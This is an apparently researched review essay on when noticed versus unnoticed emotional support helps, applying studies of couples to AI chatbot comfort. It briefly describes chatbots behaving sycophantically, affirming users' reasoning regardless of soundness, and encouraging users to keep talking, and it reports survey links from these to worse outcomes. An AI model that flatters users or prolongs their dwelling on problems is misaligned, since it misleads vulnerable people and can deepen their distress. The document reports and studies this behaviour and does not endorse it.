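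The support in this study was fairly visible to recipients, so the study compares people who noticed a moderate amount with people who noticed a lot. Recipients rated the practical support they received at 5.5 out of 7 on average. Howland and Simpson's example of low awareness was a score one standard deviation lower, which is about 4, the middle of the scale. Recipients also tended to report more practical support when observers had seen more of the invisible kind (r = .35).

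The observers' ratings of visible support also combined several of the possible causes. The ratings included both dwelling on someone's limitations, which could suggest that the person is incapable, and dwelling on how upsetting the problem was, which draws attention to distress. The study therefore can't show which one supporters should avoid. Howland and Simpson also didn't control how much support anyone gave or noticed. Someone whose anger faded by itself may have looked back and concluded that they had not needed or received much help.

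Still, the results make it unlikely that invisible support is just good listening. Howland and Simpson repeated the analyses while adjusting for how understanding and caring the partner seemed. All the results held with the recipients' ratings of the partner, and all but the one for emotional support and anxiety held with the observers' ratings. Howland and Simpson also suggest that being unaware of support matters at least when problems are not extreme, as in a seven-minute talk about exercising more.

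### Attempts to repeat the diary finding

The original team ran the most informative replication. Shrout and colleagues contacted law schools across the United States between 2001 and 2003 and analysed diaries from 312 examinees, compared with 68 in the first study. Couples filled in the diaries twice a day, so the researchers could examine mood on the same evening, the next morning and the next evening. They first applied the same statistical model as in the original study.

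Shrout and colleagues did not find the invisible support pattern. When partners reported giving emotional support, examinees were more distressed afterwards, whether or not they had noticed it. Their depressed mood was 0.12 points higher the next morning, and they were also angrier, more anxious and more tired. The examinees' own reports of receiving emotional support were associated with more vigour the next evening and less anger the same evening. The researchers tried other versions of the model and checked the quality of the data, but the difference remained. They wrote that the results led them to "back off from this simple take home message" about the special benefits of unnoticed comfort.

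The half of the original finding about noticed support failed less badly than the other half. After a day on which examinees noticed emotional support, their depressed mood the next evening was 0.065 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about −0.01 to 0.14, so it includes both zero and the first study's estimate of 0.11. The result for anxiety was similarly unclear, at 0.09 with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.19. The new data are therefore compatible with either a small increase in distress from noticing support or no increase.

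The second study did not replicate the benefit of unnoticed support. In the first study, a partner's report of giving support predicted a drop of 0.16 in depressed mood. In the second, it predicted an increase the next morning, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.18. The difference between morning and evening mood hardly explains why the effect changed direction.

This reversal makes the severity of bad days a bigger concern than in the first study. If partners step in when they see that the examinee has had a terrible day, their reports of giving support should predict distress, and here they did. The same-evening link remained after Shrout and colleagues adjusted for the examinee's morning mood and the number of stressors that day. They could not adjust for how bad those stressors were, so the partners may have been responding to distress that the diaries did not fully capture.

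One result from the same project was closer to the original finding. Gleason, Iida and colleagues (2008) found that on days when people received support, they felt closer to their partner but were also in a worse mood, on average. Both effects varied widely between people. Those who gained the most closeness tended to have the smallest drop in mood, although Shrout and colleagues note that some people experienced both effects.

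Shrout and colleagues also found that the effect of emotional support on mood varied between couples, at least on the same day and the next morning. Support worsened mood substantially in some couples and not at all in others. An average across all couples may therefore describe few of them well. The couples had volunteered and seemed more satisfied with their relationships than most, so the differences in the wider population could be even larger.

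Studies by other teams have mostly used smaller samples or different outcomes. Kroemeke and Kubicka (2018) surveyed 31 married couples in Poland for *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*. People who reported receiving more support from their spouse had fewer symptoms of depression. Invisible support, calculated as the support one spouse reported giving minus what the other reported receiving, had no overall link with depression. But the estimate was very imprecise (0.11, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.47), so the study could easily have missed a benefit or a harm. It also measured everything once, so it is open to reverse causation, which the diary studies tried to avoid.

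The evidence for unnoticed support looks better when the outcome is satisfaction with the relationship. *Does support need to be seen?* (2018) combined three diary studies of 322 married couples and linked unnoticed support with greater satisfaction the next day. The effect may be delayed because people can't credit their partner for support they didn't notice, though a pleasant week might still leave them happier with the marriage.

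Culture may also make a difference. *Cultural differences in stress and affection following social support receipt* compared people in the United States and Singapore in daily life. The Americans showed no rise in stress after receiving support, and if anything a slight fall. People in Singapore reported more stress than the Americans overall, and the gap was wider after they had received support. This resembles the finding by Taylor and colleagues that writing to ask for support was stressful for Asian and Asian American students. The study also did not find harm from receiving support in the United States, where researchers first reported it in the bar exam diaries, although it did not ask the people giving support what they had done.

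Most of these studies recruited young, educated people. The examinees in the larger diary study were 30 on average, and four fifths were white. Siedlecki and colleagues surveyed a much wider age range, with 1,111 adults aged 18 to 95. People who received more support were more satisfied with life, but perceived support, rather than received support, predicted how much negative feeling they reported. This survey cannot separate help that people barely noticed from help they found embarrassing, but it gives no reason to think that receiving support is generally bad.

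The speech experiments therefore remain the best evidence that noticing help can itself cause distress. The claim that comfort works best when it goes unnoticed is much less secure, and Bolger has since qualified it. *Invisible support and adjustment to stress*, which reported the first diary study, proposed that the most effective support is unnoticed. *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, a later review he co-wrote, describes visible support as sometimes having unintended negative effects and considers when people need invisible support instead.

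The recipient's level of distress may partly explain this. In *When visibility matters* (2013), recipients who were not distressed thought a discussion with their partner had gone less well when the partner gave more visible emotional support. With more visible support, highly distressed recipients felt better supported and thought the discussion had gone better. Invisible emotional support did not affect how either group felt about the discussion, but people who received more of it made more progress towards their goals over time.

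## When noticed support helps

The effect of noticed support depends on how distressed the recipient is, but also on whether the supporter seems to understand, whether the recipient asked for help, what they talk about and what the recipient tends to worry about. Almost all the evidence comes from couples, friends and strangers, so its implications for chatbots are still predictions.

### Feeling understood

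Maisel and Gable thought responsiveness, the understanding and care a supporter shows, might explain why noticed support sometimes helps. In their diary study, both members of each couple reported each night for 14 nights whether they had told their partner about a bad event outside the relationship, such as trouble at work. If they had, they rated statements such as "My partner understood me" from 1 to 5, and if their partner had confided in them, they rated how much they had tried to be responsive.

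The two accounts often disagreed. Recipients reported support on 337 days when their partners did not, and partners reported it on 318 days when the recipients did not. In the table, the first group of days counts as noticed support and the second as unnoticed support. Each figure is the difference in score, on a five-point scale, from days when neither person reported a conversation of this kind, after adjusting for the previous day's score. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant.

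| Outcome | Noticed, low responsiveness | Noticed, high responsiveness | Unnoticed, low responsiveness | Unnoticed, high responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.28 | (+0.02) | +0.14 | (−0.01) |
| Anxiety | +0.32 | +0.15 | (+0.13) | (−0.01) |
| Feeling connected to partner | −0.48 | +0.17 | −0.23 | (+0.06) |
| Feeling secure with partner | −0.21 | +0.09 | (−0.14) | (0.00) |

People who noticed support and felt understood were no sadder than on days without such a conversation, and they felt closer to their partner. They were still more anxious, but Maisel and Gable point out that probably nothing bad had happened on the comparison days, so some of the anxiety may have come from the problem itself rather than the support. Even when support went unnoticed, recipients were sadder and felt less connected if their partner admitted to not having tried very hard.

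Maisel and Gable counted a day as low in responsiveness if its rating was below the average, which was just over 4 out of 5. A person who gave their partner 4 for every statement therefore counted as having had a low day, so the low group mixes unhelpful conversations with ones that most people would call good. The results were the same when the researchers used the full range of ratings.

A more serious problem is that people rated their mood and their partner's response on the same evening. Someone who is miserable at bedtime may well decide that their partner did not understand. Maisel and Gable found that the previous day's mood did not predict the next day's ratings of responsiveness, but this does little to rule out an effect of mood on the same evening. This problem affects the figures for unnoticed support less, because the partner rated the response and the recipient rated the mood.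 Those figures are also smaller, which suggests that low mood may have inflated the figures for noticed support.

### Whether the person asked

Bolger and Amarel, who ran the speech experiments, thought visible support was more likely to be a net benefit if the person had asked for help. Their experiments covered only unrequested help, so they did not test this.

If unrequested help suggests to people that they can't manage on their own, help they ask for should do so less, because they already know they are stuck. They also choose the moment and the topic, which should preserve some of the sense of control that unrequested help can take away.

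Support can still have drawbacks when the recipient asks for it. Asking can itself be stressful, as it was for the Asian and Asian American students who wrote letters seeking support in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. Asking also doesn't guarantee a good response. In Maisel and Gable's diary study, all the noticed support came after the recipient had told their partner about a problem, which is close to asking for help. That support was still associated with more sadness when the recipient did not feel understood.

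The distinction matters for AI because most AI comfort is requested by a user who opens the conversation and describes the problem. If Bolger and Amarel are right, a chatbot that comforts someone about a bad day is less likely to do harm than their speech experiments suggest.

But people may get support they didn't ask for even in a conversation they started. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him word an email to his landlord and mentions that he has hardly slept. If the reply opens with a paragraph he didn't ask for about how overwhelmed he must feel, he may wonder whether he sounds like he isn't coping. This could happen often if people go to AI mainly for advice, as the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests. A wellbeing app that messages someone unprompted to ask how they're feeling would be a clearer case of unrequested support.

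### What the person needs

Even requested comfort can be more than a person needs. *When visibility matters* (Girme, Overall and Simpson, 2013) found that open comfort suited distressed recipients better than calm ones. The researchers filmed 61 couples in New Zealand as each partner spent five minutes discussing something they wanted to improve about themselves. Trained observers rated how much visible and invisible emotional support the other partner gave. Afterwards, recipients rated how upset and stressed they had been, how supported they felt, and how well the discussion had moved them towards their goal.

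For this last rating, the published coefficients give the following equation:

effect of one more point of visible support = 0.02 + 0.22 × (distress − 2.52)

All ratings ran from 1 to 7, and distress averaged 2.52. For someone who was completely calm (distress = 1), each extra point of visible support lowered the rated success of the discussion by about 0.31 points. For someone at the middle of the distress scale (distress = 4), it raised the rating by about 0.35. The effect changes direction at a distress level of about 2.4, so open reassurance seems to become useful once a person is mildly upset.

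The recipients Girme and colleagues describe as highly distressed scored one standard deviation above the average, at about 3.8, slightly below the middle of the scale. The study therefore supports comforting people who are somewhat upset, but it provides little evidence about people in severe distress.

The researchers also phoned recipients every three months for a year and asked how much progress they had made. Each extra point of invisible support in the original discussion predicted 0.36 points more progress on a seven-point scale, while visible support did not detectably predict progress (0.04). The discussion was probably a sample of how the partner usually behaved, since it would be surprising if five minutes of subtle encouragement had effects lasting a year.

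Recipients who felt more supported right after the discussion also reported more progress over the year, and this link held alongside the one for invisible support. These results therefore don't mean that people make more progress if they fail to notice support. Invisible support was also rare, averaging 1.95 out of 7, so the comparison is mostly between couples who showed hardly any and couples who showed a little more.

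Visible and unnoticed support can also differ in when they help. *Does support need to be seen?* linked visible support to greater satisfaction and greater anxiety on the same day, and unnoticed support to greater satisfaction the next day. One of its three diary studies linked this delayed benefit to people being happier with their partner's helpful behaviour, such as household chores, and with the time the couple spent together. Because a chatbot doesn't do chores, there is little reason to expect the same benefit from AI.

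*Impact of COVID-19 on psychological distress in subsequent stages of the pandemic* describes Rini and Dunkel Schetter's social support effectiveness model, which sets out what makes help effective for a person under stress. The person should get neither too little help nor too much, and the help should be of the right type, easy to get and skilfully given. It should also not leave the person feeling incompetent or indebted. A chatbot is very easy to access, but it could easily give too much help, since it will continue for as long as the user keeps typing.

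*Regulatory effectiveness of social support* (Zee, Bolger and Higgins, 2020) concentrates on two needs that people have under stress, which are to understand their situation and to feel capable of managing it. Suppose a woman gets a letter saying that she must leave her flat. A friend who sincerely says how awful this is is being responsive. A friend who reads the letter with her, finds that she has two months and helps her decide whom to ring first is also meeting both needs.

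Across eight studies, in daily life and laboratory discussions, this kind of support predicted outcomes such as better mood and stronger motivation. Zee and colleagues pooled the results and found that it predicted these outcomes more strongly than perceived responsiveness did. In one test, people who received this support were more motivated to do well in a stressful speech, and the more motivated speakers then performed better.

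In the earlier speech experiments, advice was harmful when it suggested that the participant needed help, while here support was useful when it left people feeling more able to cope. The effect of support may therefore depend more on what recipients conclude about their own ability than on whether they notice the help. However, Zee and colleagues chose outcomes such as mood and motivation because they expected this kind of support to affect them most. Responsiveness could still matter more for how close people feel to their supporter.

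### Comfort and a new way of seeing the problem

Dore and colleagues (2017) describe two main ways of using words to help someone with their emotions: validation, which means accepting the person's feelings and expressing empathy, and reappraisal, which means offering a different way of thinking about what happened. If someone has missed out on a promotion, a friend can validate their feelings by saying that anyone would be furious, or encourage reappraisal by asking whether the decision is strong evidence about the quality of their work.

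People who are upset mostly look for validation, and many believe that talking about a bad experience will make it fade. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested this belief with 89 people. Each watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film about forced child prostitution, cruelty in livestock markets and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling. While the film was playing, the researchers gave the friend, partner or sibling instructions for the conversation.

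Some of these listeners showed empathy and others stayed emotionally detached. About half of each group also offered reappraisal, saying, for example, that the footage had led to the closure of the livestock markets and that people are also capable of great good. The rest gave no opinions. Two days later, participants watched the film again.

Reappraisal helped both times. Right after the conversation, participants who had received it rated how upset they were at 6.17 out of 10, compared with 7.10 for the others. On the second viewing the gap was wider, at 5.70 compared with 7.08. Participants with an empathic listener were more upset right after talking than those with a detached one (7.01 compared with 6.23), but two days later there was no detectable difference.

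Yet people who had received empathy felt closer to their listener and less lonely straight after the conversation. Two days later they also rated the conversation as more beneficial (4.51 out of 7, compared with 3.96), although this difference was not statistically significant. Reappraisal had no detectable effect on the ratings of benefit, even though one of the three questions was whether the conversation had helped the participant see the film differently. People were apparently poor judges of which conversations had helped them recover.

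Nils and Rimé explain this by separating relief from recovery. A bad event leaves a person with a blocked goal, a damaged expectation about the world and a first interpretation of what happened, any of which can bring the emotion back. The event also makes people want closeness and care, which an empathic listener provides. But the interpretation stays the same, so the distress returns within hours, along with a new wish to talk. The person who lost the promotion feels better on Friday night after an hour with a sympathetic friend, but is as angry as before when they walk past the new manager's office on Monday.

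Their own data support only part of this account. Empathy reduced loneliness, but it did not reduce distress even briefly, so the temporary relief seems to have been mostly a feeling of closeness. The comparison was also unusual, since close friends are rarely detached listeners. The listeners who offered reappraisal had encouraging facts to share about a film that did not concern the participant personally. For someone going through a divorce, there may be no such facts, and their first interpretation may be right.

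Other experiments have found similar results. Nils and Rimé describe one from 2004 in which Lepore and colleagues also showed people an upsetting film. Participants then talked to a listener who challenged their view of it, talked to one who validated their view, talked alone, or did not talk. Only those who talked to the challenging listener recovered better than those who did not talk.

*When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2020) is closer to a chatbot user's situation because its participants talked over a computer. Some were prompted to look at a bad experience from a broader perspective, and others to recount the upsetting details. Those who took the broader view had less negative emotion and a stronger sense of closure. They also used "you" more often to mean people in general, as in "you cannot always get what you want". Both groups talked to someone,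 so the comparison cannot show whether recounting the details is worse than saying nothing.

Co-rumination is the repeated form of these unhelpful conversations, in which people frequently go over problems together and dwell on the bad feelings. Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) found that it predicted better friendships but also depression. This is a less extreme version of the film experiment's result, where the conversations that brought people closer were not the ones that helped them recover. Friends may find it hard to stop because each conversation feels good for the friendship.

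Differences in what the support contained could even explain some of the harm attributed to noticing it. According to Felix and Hooker, the question in the first bar exam diaries was whether the partner had "listened to or comforted" the examinee. They suggest that empathy, validation and listening without direction may confirm a person's negative view when it needs challenging. If an examinee spent the evening explaining why they were bound to fail and their partner nodded, the examinee would have noticed the support and might well have felt worse the next day.

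A chatbot could make co-rumination easier because, unlike a friend, it may never change the subject. Sycophantic AI, which affirms the user's reasoning whether or not it is sound, would be especially likely to leave the user's first interpretation in place. But a chatbot can also suggest another interpretation while still being empathic. In the film experiment, reappraisal did not appear to work less well when the listener was also empathic, although with only about 22 people in each condition, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

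Timing may be harder to get right. Nils and Rimé note that people are rarely open to a new perspective soon after an upsetting event, when they most want to talk. Encouraging them to reappraise the event that early may seem like a failure to understand, and lose the benefits of responsiveness.

### Who receives the support

Age may be one reason the same comforting words affect people differently. *Differential effects of received social support and mental health symptomology on affect* cites research by Scholz and colleagues in which emotional support was associated with worse mood among young adults but not among older ones. Many studies of couples use participants in their twenties, so their results may overstate the harm of noticed support for other age groups. These results may also apply better to AI comfort than to comfort in general, because adults under 30 are the most likely to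 use chatbots for emotional support.

However, the same paper's results show that noticed support doesn't always have this downside for young people. The study followed adults who had experienced trauma, half of them aged 18 to 24, and asked about their mood and support five times a day for a week. People were in a more positive mood when someone had recently shown concern for them, and their negative mood was neither higher nor lower. Symptoms of depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress did not detectably change these links.

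In that study, participants who received more practical help on average had more negative moods, but a given participant's mood was less negative when they had just received more help than usual. People who are struggling probably need more help, and each instance may still do them some good. Comparisons between people can therefore mislead, and comparing heavy and light users of a chatbot would have the same problem.

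People also differ in how much their self-worth depends on others. In 29 couples, Felix and Hooker measured what they call dependent attitudes, such as "My value as a person depends greatly on what others think of me". For 21 days, participants reported their mood and any meaningful or emotional conversation with their partner.

Among people with strongly dependent attitudes, each extra point of emotional support on a five-point scale predicted a 0.15 rise in depressed mood the next day (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.27) and an equal drop in how loved and supported they felt in general. Among people with few dependent attitudes, support had no detectable effect on mood (−0.07, interval −0.17 to 0.04). Perfectionism did not change the effect of support, although perfectionists felt worse overall.

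Felix and Hooker found that dependent people felt worse after the sort of emotionally supportive conversation that did others no harm. This is a problem for the idea that responsiveness is enough, because the study measured emotional support by asking whether the partner had cared, understood, validated the person's feelings and wanted to help, which is close to what Maisel and Gable meant by responsiveness. Felix and Hooker suggest that a person who needs approval may worry afterwards that their partner thinks less of them. The study is small, with 217 conversations in the main analysis, and it excluded anyone with a current psychological disorder, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

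Whether support helps may also depend on how a person tends to pursue goals. Zee describes a 2018 experiment in which some participants received visible or invisible support that matched this tendency. These participants felt less distressed and more capable during a stressful task. If these differences are real, an AI that comforts everyone the same way will suit some users much better than others.

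The table turns these findings into predictions for AI comfort that the user notices.

| Condition | More likely to help | Less likely to help, or harmful | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | The user feels understood and cared for | The reply misses what matters to the user | One diary study, with mood and responsiveness rated the same evening |
| Request | The user asked for this kind of support | Sympathy or advice comes unasked | Experiments show harm from unrequested help but did not test requests |
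| Distress | The user is at least mildly upset | The user is calm | One study of couples, with few very distressed people |
| Understanding and control | The user sees the problem more clearly and feels able to act | The user feels less capable | Eight studies and a pooled analysis |
| Content | Empathy comes with a new way of seeing the event | The conversation only goes over the details | Three experiments, two of them using films |
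| Age | The user is older | The user is a young adult | Mixed |
| Dependent attitudes | The user's self-worth depends little on others | The user has a strong need for approval | One small diary study |

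## Which costs of receiving help change when the helper is an AI

Many explanations for why noticed support can hurt depend on what the recipient believes about the helper. An examinee may worry that their partner thinks less of them, doubts they will pass, or is giving up an evening for their sake. People may not believe these things about a chatbot, so some of these harms may disappear. Other harms come from the conversation itself and should remain whoever the helper is. AI comfort may also lack something that makes human support worth having despite its harms.

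### Fear of judgement

The best evidence that AI removes a cost concerns the fear of being judged. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reported six studies with 3,341 employed Americans. In an earlier pilot study, participants expected much less judgement from AI, rating humans' capacity to judge others negatively at 6.20 out of 7 and AI systems' at 3.76.

Three of the six studies measured fear of judgement. In two of them, participants imagined arriving late for work at a university bookshop and heard a recording of their supervisor being rude about it. They wrote about what had happened and then heard a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but some believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from a coworker. In the larger study, some believed instead that it came from a stranger at a support hotline. In the third study,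 participants described a real incident, such as a stranger's rudeness in a restaurant, and got a single reply from either GPT-3.5 Turbo or another participant.

The table shows how people who received AI support differed from those who received human support, in standard deviations. Negative figures mean the AI group felt better.

| Outcome | Recorded message (600 people) | Recorded message (1,099 people) | Live reply (448 people) |
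|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of judgement | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| Negative mood | −0.28 | −0.23 | No significant difference |
| Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.30 | No significant difference |
| Stress | −0.37 | −0.27 | No significant difference |

Because the recorded message was always the same, the differences in the first two studies must come from what people believed about its source. In the live study, AI support still reduced fear of judgement, but people who received it felt no better overall than those who heard from a human. Raveendhran and Foulk had expected this, because the quality of live replies varies. They did find an indirect effect, in which AI support reduced fear of judgement and people with less of that fear were less distressed. But the link between fear and distress is a correlation, and people who were upset for other reasons may also have worried more about the impression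 they made.

Fear was also low in the live study, so the AI had little of it to reduce. Fear averaged 1.74 out of 5 after a human reply and 1.39 after an AI one. In the imagined scenario, where the human helper was often a coworker, it averaged more than 3.

These studies covered minor slights, and participants rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. The three studies in the table had no group without support, so they can't show whether the AI's message did any good or only did less harm than the same words from a person. The human helpers were all strangers or imaginary coworkers. Someone who trusts their sister completely may not fear her judgement, so talking to an AI instead wouldn't reduce that fear.

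Some of this fear is also mistaken. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people what they expected from sharing an emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI. On average, they expected the stranger to be 1.32 points more judgemental than the AI. In two experiments, participants then exchanged messages with one or the other for five minutes. Those who talked to a stranger found them 1.23 points less judgemental than expected, while those who talked to an AI found it 0.52 points less judgemental than expected. If both groups started with the average expectations, the gap between human and AI shrank by about half, from 1.32 points to about 0.6.

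The expected advantage also depended on which partner participants preferred before the conversation. Those who said they would prefer an AI expected it to be much less judgemental than a stranger, but those who said they would prefer a human expected no difference.

Shi and colleagues then assigned partners at random, regardless of what participants had chosen. Participants who wanted an AI and got one were 1.22 points more satisfied than those who wanted an AI and got a human, and also found their partner more empathic. Participants who wanted a human but got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who wanted and got a human, but did not find the AI significantly more empathic or the conversation more enjoyable. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether participants had wanted an AI or a human, so people probably reacted differently to similar replies. AI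 comfort may reduce the fear of judgement mainly for people who choose an AI because of that fear.

### Burden and indebtedness

People often avoid asking friends for help to spare the friend. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. Respondents could give several reasons for turning to AI instead of a person. The most common, given by 62.4 percent, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone, while 53.0 percent feared judgement or misunderstanding. Only 30.7 percent said they could not afford professional support, and 71.3 percent were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

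Not wanting to be a burden is different from having nobody to ask. At least 22 percent of the sample must have mentioned burden without saying they had no one they trusted to talk to, since only 40.1 percent said that. One respondent, who was in therapy, used AI to get through panic attacks because they did not want to burden others.

The survey is better evidence of why these people used AI for support than of how common their motives are. Everyone in the sample had already used AI this way, and the answer options included more reasons related to other people than to access to care. The survey also could not show whether people who used AI to avoid burdening others felt better as a result.

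Burden and indebtedness are related, but a person can feel one without the other. Someone may worry about keeping a tired friend awake even if the friend would never expect a favour back. Another respondent feared that people would want them to be useful in return for emotional support. A chatbot doesn't get tired, and users don't owe it favours, so AI comfort should remove most of both feelings. This is a prediction, because the survey measured what people hoped to avoid, not how indebted they felt after talking to an AI.

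As with judgement, the fear of being a burden may be exaggerated. Varadarajan and colleagues describe research by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others would be to help and how good helpers would feel, and overestimated how inconvenient helping would be. Varadarajan and colleagues hypothesize that someone who takes every problem to an AI may have fewer chances to discover that their friends are happy to listen. They also note that fears about burdening others may be justified during a crisis or in an unsafe relationship.

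One respondent found it hard to stop using AI and connected this with having pushed people away because they feared being a burden. Their account suggests that people who turn to AI to avoid burdening others could find it hard to stop. But another respondent said AI had been a consistent resource without replacing the people in their life.

### The message of inefficacy

Comfort from an AI may imply less about the recipient's ability to cope than comfort from a friend. A friend who offers comfort has usually noticed something, so the recipient can infer from the offer how they seem to others. They can infer much less from the comfort of a chatbot that comforts nearly everyone.

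An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she isn't coping. Her friend would offer comfort 80 percent of the time if she weren't coping and 10 percent of the time if she were. By Bayes' rule, an offer from the friend should raise her estimate to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67 percent.

If a chatbot would comfort her 95 percent of the time when she isn't coping and 90 percent of the time when she is, the same calculation gives 21 percent, so she learns almost nothing from its comfort about whether she is coping.

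However, experiments on help at work suggest that people don't discount an AI's offers in this way. In Harari and Amir's *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), 761 full-time workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, while others read that a message offering help had appeared as they worked. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated how threatened they felt, using statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

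| Helper | Help after a request | Help without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, whether it came from ChatGPT or a colleague. For unrequested help, the difference between the two helpers was small and not statistically significant. But requested help was more threatening when it came from ChatGPT, so asking for help lowered the threat by only 0.33 points with ChatGPT, compared with 1.00 with the colleague. People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept the help.

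In a second experiment with 571 workers, the helper was an AI built into PowerPoint. Some participants read that it had offered to help and asked whether it should proceed, while others read that it had already produced a draft. Participants found both more threatening than help they had requested, with average threat ratings of 2.93 and 2.84, compared with 2.47. Asking for permission made no detectable difference. This makes more sense if the offer itself implies that the person needs help. If unrequested help hurt mainly by taking away control, we would expect asking first to make it less threatening, because the person could say no.

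These were imagined situations involving tasks, not comfort, and nobody in them received help. Harari and Amir chose a presentation because it makes people think about their competence. Someone might be embarrassed to need help with their slides but not to need comfort after a funeral. So the experiments make it plausible that unrequested sympathy from an AI can suggest that someone isn't coping, but they don't test this.

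Harari and Amir suggest that requested help from a colleague feels less threatening because colleagues help one another and expect to return favours. If so, the lack of obligation that attracts people who fear being a burden may also have a drawback, because asking an AI for help is not part of an ordinary exchange between equals. Another possible explanation is that using ChatGPT for part of their job makes people wonder whether they could be replaced, a worry that has no clear equivalent when they ask it for comfort.

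For now, the safest prediction is that unrequested AI comfort still has this cost, and that comfort has less of it when the user asks for it. This difference will matter more as people start using AI agents that can act unprompted.

### Attention to the problem, and poor help

Talking about a problem keeps attention on it, whether the listener is a person or an AI. An AI may make this worse because it will keep discussing the problem for as long as the person does. A friend who changes the subject can seem unsympathetic, but also gives the person something else to think about. If someone starts telling a chatbot about an argument with their brother at eleven at night, each reply can prompt more detail, and they may still be going over it at one in the morning.

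Co-rumination between friends predicts depression, but a conversation with an AI could be less absorbing and so easier to leave.

Varadarajan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. People who said an AI had encouraged them to keep talking to it tended to rely on it more. The correlation was weak (0.24), however, and people who already relied on the AI may have had more of the long conversations in which such encouragement appears. Respondents who said AI had helped them organise their thoughts reported more good outcomes after their conversations and fewer bad ones. This fits the idea that outcomes depend on whether the conversation moves on from the upsetting details, not simply on how long it lasts.

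Experiments with short, structured conversations also suggest that talking to an AI about a problem doesn't have to prolong distress. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session in which a chatbot brought up a painful belief about the breakup, offered an interpretation that contradicted it, and checked whether the person's feelings had changed. Seven days later, those who had used the chatbot were less distressed than those who had only filled in assessments. There was tentative evidence of a smaller benefit a month after the session.

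In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with 100 employees of a technology company. A chatbot asked each employee 11 questions about a stressful situation. The first seven helped them describe what had happened and how they had thought, felt and reacted. The last four encouraged them to see the situation differently, for example as a challenge instead of a threat. The chatbot then summarised the conversation and told them that the structured part was over. Their stress about the situation fell by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, so some of this fall might have happened without the chatbot.

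Both chatbots led the user towards a new interpretation and then ended the conversation. General assistants and companion apps may do neither, so these results give little reassurance about a two-hour conversation that mostly repeats how unfair the situation is. Less structured conversations can also bring relief, however. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study in which venting with the help of an AI reduced negative feelings. A more direct test would randomly assign people to open-ended conversations that either continue as long as the person likes or come to a natural close, and measure their distress the next day.

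An AI can also be bad at helping, as a person can. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81.2 percent of respondents had received generic or repetitive replies, and 73.8 percent had experienced sycophancy. Both were associated with worse outcomes after conversations, after adjusting for how distressed people were and how often they used AI. One respondent said that ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, which made them feel worse. Forgetting may matter more when someone has described a painful memory than when they want a recipe, because it may seem like proof that nobody was listening.

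### The sense that someone chose to care

A chatbot comforts almost everyone, which may make its comfort less threatening but also means that the comfort shows little about how much the recipient matters. A sign of concern is informative only if the helper might not have given it. A friend who answers a message at midnight shows that they care, because they could have ignored it.

Labelling studies test something close to this by keeping the words the same and changing who people think wrote them. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine such studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labelled as either human or AI. They rated replies with the human label as more empathic and supportive, and those replies also produced more positive and fewer negative emotions.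 When participants suspected that a supposedly human reply had been written with AI help, they found it less supportive.

The label mattered most when the reply emphasised care or sharing the person's feelings. This fits better with a belief that an AI can understand a situation but cannot care about it than with a general dislike of AI, which would presumably have lowered ratings of every kind of reply about equally. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human response rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

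The size of this effect is less clear. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated advice labelled as human 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than the same advice labelled as AI. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone. Comfort may differ from medical advice, but these results suggest that a friend who uses a chatbot to write a sympathetic message may lose much of the credit for sending it if the recipient finds out.

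But an AI's words can be good enough to make up for being labeled as AI. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that an AI label reduced this benefit. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by both. This is the relevant comparison for most chatbot users, because they know they are talking to an AI.

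The results of Raveendhran and Foulk's other three studies differ from the findings on labels. In two of them, everyone talked to the same chatbot, but some believed it was a trained person at a support hotline. Those who knew it was an AI were more likely to find it more empathic than they had expected. On a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected", their average in one study was 71.9, compared with 65.5 for those who believed it was a person. Most of the difference from Rubin and colleagues' results comes from asking people to compare the empathy with their expectations. People expect so little empathy from AI that an ordinary kind reply exceeds their expectations, though it can still seem less caring than the same words from a person.

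It does not explain everything, because in one of these studies people also rated the support as more effective when they knew it came from an AI. In the last study, which used real human helpers, the difference in perceived effectiveness was not statistically significant. Any benefit from surprise should also shrink as people get used to sympathetic chatbots.

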